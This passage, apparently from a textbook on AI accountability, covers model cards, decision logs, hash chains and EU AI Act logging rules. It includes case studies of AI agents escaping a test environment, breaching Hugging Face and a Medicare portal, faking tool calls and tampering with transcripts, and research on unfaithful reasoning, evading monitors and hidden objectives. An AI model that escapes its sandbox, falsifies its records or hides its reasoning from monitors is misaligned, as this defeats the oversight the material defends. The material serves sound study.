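Mamirov and colleagues observe that developers rarely update a model's documentation after major changes to the model. One cause is that they keep the same information in several places. In the laboratory study reported in *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), all but two participants in the control group updated the model card without changing the matching notes in their code notebook, so the card and the notebook contradicted each other. Six of the eight people who used DocML, a tool that builds the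 card from the notebook, avoided this problem. The study couldn't show whether this benefit lasts over months of real work.

The lender could also have its software refuse to run any model whose hash differs from the one on the card. This would force someone to open the card whenever the model changes, though they might update only the hash. The check also wouldn't help if borrowers changed but the model didn't, as in a recession, so the card still needs a review date.

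Developers also choose what to disclose. The lender could report that its score wrongly refuses 8% of good borrowers and leave out the breakdown by age, and everything on the card would still be true. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined cards for models that write code and found that the cards focused on model and data governance and largely neglected social and labour issues. Scores varied widely between model families but little within them, which suggests that disclosure depends mainly on the developer's policy.

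The best remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose the questions. Mamirov and colleagues propose a core set of 20 to 30 fields for every high-impact model. Developers should be free to answer "not tested" but not to remove a question. If an answer would expose trade secrets or help an attacker, the developer can give it to an auditor or regulator and say publicly that it has done so.

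Some documents have their fields filled in but contain little useful information. Erfan and colleagues found that 99.99% of their bills of materials had a description, but only 0.22% had a meaningful one instead of placeholder text. The average bill still scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, partly because 20 of the points are for basic format fields that the tool fills in for every model. They recommend that tools check the content of each field, not only whether it contains text.

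A simple way to test a model card is to give it to someone who has never seen the model and ask whether a bank branch can use the score for mortgages, which group the model disadvantages most, and who can switch it off. If they can't answer from the card, it is inadequate, even if every field is filled in.

Language models make it easy to produce model cards that look complete. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) used a language model to write cards for 48 popular models from their files and research papers. Twenty-six of the cards were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. The errors came mainly from speculation and from citations that didn't support the text. Most developers would probably get worse results, because the 48 models already had unusually long cards, and quality depended strongly on whether the language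 model had a research paper to work from.

Toma and colleagues also used a language model to sort existing cards into standard sections. It put almost everything in the right place, but typically lost 4.5% of the information, or about three facts from a card with 69. The researchers suggest that people check the sections where errors are most common. For the lender, those would probably be the limits and excluded uses. A language model could copy the three inputs and the 50% threshold from the lender's code, but it couldn't report that nobody had tested the score on business loans unless someone had recorded that.

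## Recording individual decisions and actions

An auditor can learn from a model card how often the lender refuses reliable borrowers because of its score, but not what happened to a particular applicant. The lender needs a decision record to show that, and it has to create the record at the time of the decision because some of the facts soon change or disappear.

### What a loan record has to hold

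For the applicant whom the lender refused at a 69% risk of default, the record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | Two missed payments, debt at 44% of income, three years in job | What did the lender believe about the applicant? |
| Data sources | Payments and debt from a credit bureau file, fetched at 09:58 UTC; years in job from the application form | Who supplied a wrong figure? |
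| Model and threshold | Loan score 1.4, with the file's hash; 50% limit, in force since 1 October | Which rules applied that day? |
| Output | Log-odds of 0.8, 69% risk, refuse | What did the model recommend? |
| Reason given | "Two missed payments and high debt" | What did the lender tell the applicant? |
| Human action | Loan officer 217 had the case open for 40 seconds and confirmed the refusal | Who could have stopped it? |
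| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:02 UTC | What did the lender know at that point? |

Suppose the credit bureau discovers in November that the missed payments were somebody else's and corrects its file. Anyone who runs the score on the corrected data gets a 31% risk and an approval, and might conclude that the officer refused a good applicant for no reason. The stored input shows that the score worked as designed on a wrong figure, and the recorded data source shows where that figure came from.

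The threshold matters for a similar reason. If the lender changed its 70% limit at the end of September, an investigator who doesn't know which limit applied can't say whether the lender should have refused an applicant at 69%.

Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often record the inputs and outputs of an AI service but leave out the model version, the configuration, the thresholds and any later processing that shaped the result.

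### What an agent's record adds

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. A reviewer can learn little from the final answer about how the agent reached it, so the record also needs to include the instructions the agent received, the text it retrieved, each tool call and its result, its permissions, and any human approvals.

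Suppose the lender uses an agent to check payslips, and an applicant hides an instruction in the file, in white text, to mark the income as verified. A record of the output contains only "income verified". If the lender also stored the text the agent retrieved, an investigator can find the hidden instruction. A record of the tool calls shows that the agent never contacted the employer. A record of the agent's permissions shows that it could verify an income without anyone's approval, and the investigator can then ask who gave it that permission.

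Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, proposes that agents also record their assumptions, the alternatives they rejected and the uncertainty they encountered. These records would be useful leads, but much of their content would be the agent's own account of itself, and whether such accounts are faithful is a separate problem.

### Replaying a decision or only reading about it

If the lender has kept the version of the model that made the decision, an investigator can replay the decision by running the stored input through it. For our applicant, this gives log-odds of 0.8 again, which confirms the recorded output. The investigator can also change one input and see whether the decision changes, as in a counterfactual explanation. Both checks also work on a model that people can't read, such as the bank's 800 trees, provided the bank has kept the model file and the software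 that ran it.

A language model hosted by a provider is much harder to replay. The provider may have replaced the model since the decision, and even the same model's output is usually partly random. The web pages and databases that an agent consulted may have changed too. The investigator then has only the record, which may show that the agent opened a certain document before it acted, but not whether it would have acted differently without that document.

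A deployer can keep some ability to replay an agent's decisions by paying for access to a fixed model version until the complaint period ends and by storing the results of every tool call. The investigator should run the case many times and report how often the agent takes the same action, because a single rerun could differ by chance.

### Making changes to the record visible

Someone who made a bad decision may want to change the record of it. A hash chain makes this detectable. Software calculates a hash for each entry from the record itself and the hash of the entry before it:

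hash of entry n = H(record n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is the hash function. Suppose an officer alters record 2 in a chain of four. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash on file if the officer changes only record 2 | Hash on file if the officer also recalculates the hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a41f | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | 7c09 | 7c09, but the altered record gives e5d2 | e5d2 |
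| 3 | 18be | 18be | 93a7 |
| 4 | d360 | d360 | 4f1c |

If the officer changes only the record, anyone who recalculates the hashes finds a mismatch at entry 2. If the officer also replaces that entry's hash with e5d2, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because entry 3's hash depends on the old value, 7c09. Once the officer replaces all three later hashes, the chain is consistent again.

The forgery is now visible only to someone who knows that the last hash used to be d360, so the lender must give the last hash to somebody the officer can't influence, such as an outside auditor. The auditor can't learn anything useful about the applicants from the hash. If the lender sends the hash once a day, the officer can still rewrite, undetected, anything recorded since the last one was sent.

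A hash chain doesn't prove that the records are true or complete. If the officer writes "reviewed in full" after glancing at the case, the chain preserves that false statement. A decision that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain. The lender can catch some omissions by having a separate system number each application on arrival, then checking that every number has a decision record.

### What the EU AI Act requires

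Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 12 requires providers to design these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let the deployer monitor how it runs. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty for the logs they control.

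These articles leave much unspecified. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. For a credit-scoring system, the provider has to work out which events serve the three purposes, which don't include explaining an individual refusal to the applicant. If an applicant complains after eight months, the lender may have lawfully deleted the logs, unless banking rules required it to keep them longer. None of the three articles requires a hash chain or anything similar.

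The Act also exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring. A bank would probably have these duties for its credit-scoring system but not for the fraud detector that freezes customers' payments.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The published accounts draw on several sets of records, so they are an unusually good example of what records can establish.

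Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that language models helped its team analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. They helped the team reconstruct the timeline in hours instead of days, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The team first tried commercial hosted models, but they refused to process the log because it was full of real attack commands, so the team ran an open-weight model on its own machines. The log showed what the attacker had done, but Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents were responsible.

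The two companies answered that by comparing records. In its technical report, OpenAI says that on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service in its evidence.

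The most detailed account of the agents' conduct is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a software repository that the agents had turned into a message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

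The records were detailed enough to follow individual agents. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose unrelated data. After another agent reproduced the attack and posted it, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in.

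METR also tested how complete its records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. It estimated from this that the records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR could not replay the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, so METR had to rely on reading the records.

The records had several faults:

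- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked tool calls. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" as the result. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but couldn't rule out better fakes.
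- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board in any important way, but can't exclude it.

A hash chain could have helped with the last problem if someone outside the agents' reach had held the hashes from before 19 July. It would not have helped with the faked tool calls, because the false results were already in the transcript when the system first wrote it.

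OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate tool calls, but none of them affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR says agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received. Both statements can be true only if METR's transcripts differed from those logs or OpenAI overlooked the altered outputs that METR found.

The accounts also differ on motive. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later reconstruction in which Hugging Face matched about 17,600 actions to the agents' logs and concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. OpenAI also describes them as looking for answers. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. METR had read the agents' written reasoning, which is better evidence of motive than a list of commands,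 but only to the extent that it reflects what actually drove their actions.

METR's conclusions have limits. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that METR took some time to notice, and METR says it might not have noticed if the agents had lied. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report.

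OpenAI had good records and plenty of warning, but they didn't prevent the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the repository as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the repository. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

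OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the message board. People saw the fault and understood part of it, but didn't act strongly enough. OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The account of the missed warnings also comes from OpenAI, because METR had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its investigation.

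### The Medicare portal

The second case began earlier but came to light later. An OpenAI agent with a research task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November 2026:

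| Date (2026, eastern Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff see the email |

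The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies learned of the breach nine days after the email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, which is also correct because it was still 18 June in UTC. Records should therefore always include the time zone.

The breach might have stayed unknown without OpenAI's records. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Australia might not have discovered it without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why its own systems had missed the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

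OpenAI also used the records to describe the damage. In its email, it says that the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI also says it found no evidence of access to patient-level records. The reliability of that finding depends on how complete OpenAI's records are, and the July transcripts had gaps. The agency's server logs could provide an independent check if they captured the agent's requests.

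But nobody looked at the records in time to stop the agent, and OpenAI took almost two months to find the incident. It then waited at least 29 more days before telling the agency. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. Better logs wouldn't have shortened that second delay, but a deadline for notifying the victim might have. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

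### Who holds the records and what they cost

The organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. If a lender uses a hosted language model to check payslips, the lender has the application and the decision letter, the provider knows which model version ran, and a software supplier may have the prompt. Piernot argues that EU law is getting better at settling who is legally responsible, but that it often remains unclear whether anyone can reconstruct the decision.

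The lender can deal with much of this in its contracts, which could require each supplier to return the model version with every answer, keep its logs for as long as the lender keeps its own, and hand them over within a fixed number of days. Every party should also store the same reference number for each request. OpenAI and Hugging Face had no such number, and connected their investigations because the same stolen credentials turned up in both.

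Records of simple decisions take up little storage. If a loan record takes up 2 kilobytes, a million of them fit into 2 gigabytes. Agents produce much larger records. METR found that transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. At about four bytes per token, a transcript of 5 million tokens takes up 20 megabytes, as much as 10,000 loan records.

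Reviewing transcripts can cost more than storing them. Information Age reports that OpenAI is using its models to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. If OpenAI had deleted transcripts after 30 days to save money, its August review would have found no trace of what the agent did in June. Organisations might do better to keep every tool call that reached an outside system for much longer than the rest of the transcript.

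Keeping decision records for longer is worse for privacy, because they contain people's debts, jobs and payment histories. Data protection law also limits how long an organisation may keep such data. If the records are in a hash chain, deleting one breaks the link to the next. The lender can store the personal data separately and put only a hash of it in the chain, so that deleting the data leaves the chain intact.

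Someone could work out an applicant's data from a plain hash, even after the lender deletes the original. With up to 20 missed payments, high or low debt, and up to 50 years in a job, there are only 21 × 2 × 51 = 2,142 possible combinations, so a computer could hash them all in an instant and see which one matches. The lender therefore has to add a long random number to each applicant's data before hashing it, and delete that number along with the data.

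Attackers want the information in logs, and they may also want to alter it. The log of the July attack referred to stolen credentials, and Hugging Face said one benefit of using its own model was that none of those credentials left its systems. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people, but a method that fooled the scorer would also work against people. A separate system should therefore write each agent's record, and the agent should have no way to edit or delete it.

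### A proposal for systems that nobody fully understands

Dykstra, a researcher at the defence contractor RTX BBN Technologies, starts from the view that no one will ever fully understand AI systems like these. Dykstra argues that people have long delegated work to one another under contracts, licences and professional duties. If a colleague signs off on a change, others can question or sanction that person. When an AI agent approves a change, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has decided in advance who will be.

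Dykstra calls the proposed remedy "accountable partial understanding" and sets six conditions for it. The examples in the last column apply them to the lender's payslip agent.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded scope and explicit assumptions | State what a claim covers and what has to be true for it to hold | The agent reads payslips in two formats and assumes that the employer exists |
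| Inspectable evidence | Keep evidence that people can check without relying on the agent | The payslip itself and the payroll service's reply |
| Assigned responsibility | Make a person or role answerable for accepting the evidence and the remaining uncertainty | The head of consumer lending |
| Visible residual unknowns | Write down what nobody knows or has tested | Nobody has tested the agent on foreign payslips |
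| Actionability | Give each person information they can act on | A loan officer can see why a check failed and repeat it by hand |
| Temporal maintenance | Notice when a change makes earlier evidence out of date | A new model version loses the power to verify income until someone tests it |

Dykstra also wants the system that checks an action to be independent of the one that performed it. If a coding agent writes a patch, writes the tests and then reports that the patch passed, there has been no independent check. Two models with the same prompts, tools and data don't count as independent either. METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to study an attack that involved GPT-5.6 Sol falls short of this standard, though METR acknowledged this and had no other practical way to review the material.

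Two measures would show whether such arrangements work. The first is evidence linkage, the share of claims behind an action that can be traced to evidence, stated assumptions and a responsible person. The lender could calculate it from a sample of approved loans. If "income verified" can be traced to a payroll reply but "employer exists" can't be traced to anything, the score is one out of two.

The second, invalidation latency, is the time a system takes to recognise that earlier understanding no longer applies. An auditor could secretly change a prompt or a tool permission, then time how long someone takes to notice and restrict what the agent may do. The July breach gives a rough real-world estimate of about 55 days. OpenAI's tests relied on the agents being isolated from one another. Its staff first saw evidence against this around 26 May, and the company stopped the ExploitGym runs for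 good around 20 July.

Dykstra supports this proposal with arguments and hypothetical cases, not experiments. Dykstra acknowledges that the design principles build on familiar controls, such as independent review and giving each program as few permissions as possible, and that the approach cannot remove unknown dangers. It also depends on somebody acting on what the records show. OpenAI's responders had inspectable evidence on 27 June and still let the test continue. Assigned responsibility might have changed that decision if a named person had had to accept the risk in writing, but the signature might also have been a formality. Researchers could help settle this by simulating an incident, with some teams working under the six conditions and others under their usual procedures, and timing how long each team takes to stop the agent.

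## How far language models and agents can be made transparent

Investigators of the July breach could follow what each agent did, but they disagreed about why. Anyone who has the formula for the lender's points score can work out the reason for every decision. A language model has no formula that a person could follow, so investigators have to look for the reason in other ways.

### Why the earlier remedies don't carry over

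The simplest remedy for an unreadable model is to replace it with a readable one. On loan data, the replacement is somewhat less accurate. For language tasks, it would lose nearly all of the original's ability, because nobody has built a readable model that can check payslips in any format or write working software.

Post hoc explanations also fit language models badly. LIME and SHAP alter a fixed list of inputs, and a letter has no such list. If the software treats each word of a 300-word letter as an input that is either present or absent, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. It can test a sample of them, but most would be broken sentences, and deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of those that aren't. The model's output is also a page of text instead of one score, so it isn't clear what the credits given to each word should add up to. Counterfactuals have a similar problem,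 since there are endless ways to reword a request and no obvious way to decide which is closest to the original.

A language model can also write its own explanation. If a loan officer asks an agent why it marked an income as verified, the agent will give a fluent answer, but the same model generates that answer, and it may have little to do with how the model reached its decision. Reviewers can find such explanations convincing even when the output being explained is wrong.

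Two better places to look are the text the model writes before it answers and the numbers it computes as it runs.

### Why reasoning text can be evidence

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long ones. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can be part of the computation, because the model takes what it has already written as input for what it writes next.

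Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a model must sometimes write out its reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed series of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to write from human language.

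Models often write down their reasoning even on easier tasks that don't require it. Korbak and colleagues report that models which exploit a flaw in their training or follow instructions from a malicious website often write this openly in their reasoning. A monitor, usually another language model, can read the reasoning and flag or block suspicious actions.

This leaves two gaps. The model may write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and compute the rest internally. Some harmful actions, such as accepting a forged payslip, also need very little reasoning.

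### Testing reasoning text with a hint

To find out whether reasoning text leaves out something important, researchers plant an influence on the answer and see whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B. Then they ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint has probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the professor. The faithfulness rate is:

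switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

If a hint changes 30 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 21 of those cases, the rate is 70%.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested models with six kinds of hint. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often made up false arguments for those answers. They mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

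Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and was almost unrelated to model size.

This looks much better than Anthropic's result, but the two studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 was in both, and its rate was 74.8% in the newer one instead of 39%. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge was more lenient, and that the model itself may have changed. The choice of judge made a large difference even within the newer study. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent the unclear cases to a panel of three language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%:

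| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

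The two methods' results differ most on the professor hint. A keyword search counts any mention of an expert, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A model that mentions the professor and then gives an unrelated argument passes the keyword search but can fail Claude Sonnet 4's check. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with keywords and the panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. A provider that advertises a faithfulness rate should therefore also publish the hints and the judge's instructions.

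Mentions of hints were much less common in models' final answers than in their reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, they appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of answers. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of reasoning texts and in no answers. A deployer that sees or stores only the answers therefore loses most of this evidence.

Planted hints are artificial, but researchers also find unfaithful reasoning without them. For example, they can ask a model whether loan A costs more than loan B, and then whether B costs more than A. If it answers yes both times and argues well for each, at least one argument can't be the real reason for its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists this kind of inconsistency among the usual signs of unfaithful reasoning. It finds that models trained to reason at length are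 generally more faithful, though not entirely.

### What a missing hint proves

Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that no short text can list everything that influenced a large computation. The study applied other tests to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. One test replaced the whole text with an ellipsis to see whether the answer changed, and another made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For some models, more than half of these chains of thought passed one of the other tests, which means the written reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

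They also sampled each response 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. If 10 out of 100 samples mention the hint, the chance of seeing a mention is 10% with one sample and about 84% with 16. In the experiment, Google's small model Gemma 3 reached almost 90% with 16 samples when the hint came from a professor, while the other two models in that comparison stayed below 50%. More samples hardly helped when the hint was hidden in metadata or visual marks.

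This is a good reason not to call every omission a deception. But an auditor has only the one chain of thought that the model wrote before it acted, so for accountability an incomplete reason can be as bad as a false one. If an agent approved a loan because of an instruction hidden in a payslip, it doesn't help the auditor that the agent would have mentioned the instruction in one of 15 other runs.

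### Whether reasoning text helps a monitor

A monitor needs only enough evidence to catch misconduct, not a complete account of the model's reasoning. Exame reports that researchers have found situations in which monitors reading the reasoning text caught problems that they missed when they saw only the actions.

Seeing a model's reasoning can also make a monitor miss more violations. In a simulation by AISI, which Exame also describes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by the company's earlier GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The published results don't include the number of records or a reason for the difference. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified, as a persuasive explanation can for a human reviewer.

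AISI also warns that models from the same family may have the same blind spots. OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to process full reasoning texts only with OpenAI's models, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. An organisation that relies on a monitor should test it on planted violations, with and without the reasoning text, and preferably with a model from another company.

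Reasoning text can also show that a test is unrealistic. In November 2026, OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they might be under evaluation. According to Exame, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions analysed from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A model that identifies a possible test may behave better than it otherwise would, so good results on that test are weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

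### Why this evidence may not last

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) describes this inability as reassuring, since a model that can't steer its reasoning text can't easily hide things from a monitor. GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

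In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect the trend to continue. They measured how well models solve problems without writing reasoning, and how well models can control the reasoning they do write. Models that were better at predicting text in their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase control over written reasoning, as could training on text written by other models. The team calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor. But if the measures are roughly right, the ordinary ways of improving a model also make its reasoning text less useful as evidence.

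New architectures might also reduce transparency by letting models reason at length without writing anything down, as Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025. GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends a token through some of the same layers more than once and so allows more steps between written words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Both men had signed the 2025 paper, which recommended that developers measure how well others can monitor their models, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

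Developers may also be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning text for being informative about the model's output. They measure this with mutual information:

information in the reasoning = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty left after reading the reasoning

If a model refuses half of all requests, an observer who hasn't read its reasoning has one bit of uncertainty about whether it will refuse a given request. Reading the reasoning removes the whole bit if it always makes the outcome clear, and none of it if it never helps. Bakker and Anwar report that this training improved monitoring in all three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor.

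Training with this reward could make a model's reasoning more useful for predicting what the model will do without revealing more about why. For example, reasoning that argues clearly for answer C lets an observer predict C perfectly, even if it never mentions the professor who suggested C.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a neural network's computation from its internal numbers, called activations. They can't read these one at a time, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and a high value doesn't show which of them is present.

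One solution is to search for features, which are patterns across many neurons that each correspond to one recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations x as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern and each a is its strength. Training minimises this sum:

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

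The strengths can't be negative, so the second term keeps most of them at zero, much as the penalty in CORELS keeps a rule list short. Researchers then name a pattern by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. If a pattern appears mainly in texts about loan refusals, they might call it "refused credit".

A name for what a component does is a guess until someone tests it. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two similar prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and copy one component's activations from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component carries information about the country. Researchers can repeat such tests to trace a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour.

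Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used related methods to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. That method is valid, but it wasn't the one the researchers had traced.

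An auditor who read only the explanation would have had no reason to doubt it. The model had probably learned to add through one kind of training and learned to describe addition from the many human explanations in its data.

Anthropic's researchers said their tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when it succeeded, tracing captured only part of the computation. An auditor who needs to explain a particular decision therefore can't count on it.

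*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that companies should design models for this kind of inspection, but also lists serious problems with current methods. Sparse autoencoders can find different features when retrained, and several explanations may fit the same behaviour equally well, as in the late-fee example. Interpretability work also takes a lot of computing power and expert time, and tools such as activation patching don't yet scale to the largest models.

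Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, cite the benchmark AxBench, in which simpler methods such as prompting or further training often changed a model's behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods did. They want researchers to compare their methods with such alternatives and to show that an insight led to a better decision. The addition example is a striking discovery, but it is not yet useful by that standard because nobody needed it to get the sum right.

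### Searching for a hidden objective

An audit is a more practical test. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training. One flaw was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The model also learned to conceal its objective when asked about it.

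Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model, without knowing what objective the researchers had planted in it. Three had the model's parameters and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to get the model to reveal the objective.

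This auditing exercise is better evidence than most demonstrations of interpretability, because the teams looking for the fault hadn't planted it. But it tested only one model, and the teams knew it was an exercise. The result also can't show how much access to the model's internals helped, because the successful teams had the training data as well. A fairer comparison would give some teams only the data and others only the parameters.

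Most deployers are in a position like the fourth team's. A bank that uses a hosted language model can send it messages but can't see its parameters or training data. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's internals, but many of the most powerful models are proprietary. The bank could ask its provider to share audit results or give an outside auditor full access, but it couldn't repeat the audit itself.

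An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds a problem. According to Orgad and colleagues, the problem of verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms is "largely unsolved", even when anyone can download the model. The proofs about undetectable backdoors are one reason to expect verification to stay difficult, at least for some kinds of network.

### Useful evidence or false assurance

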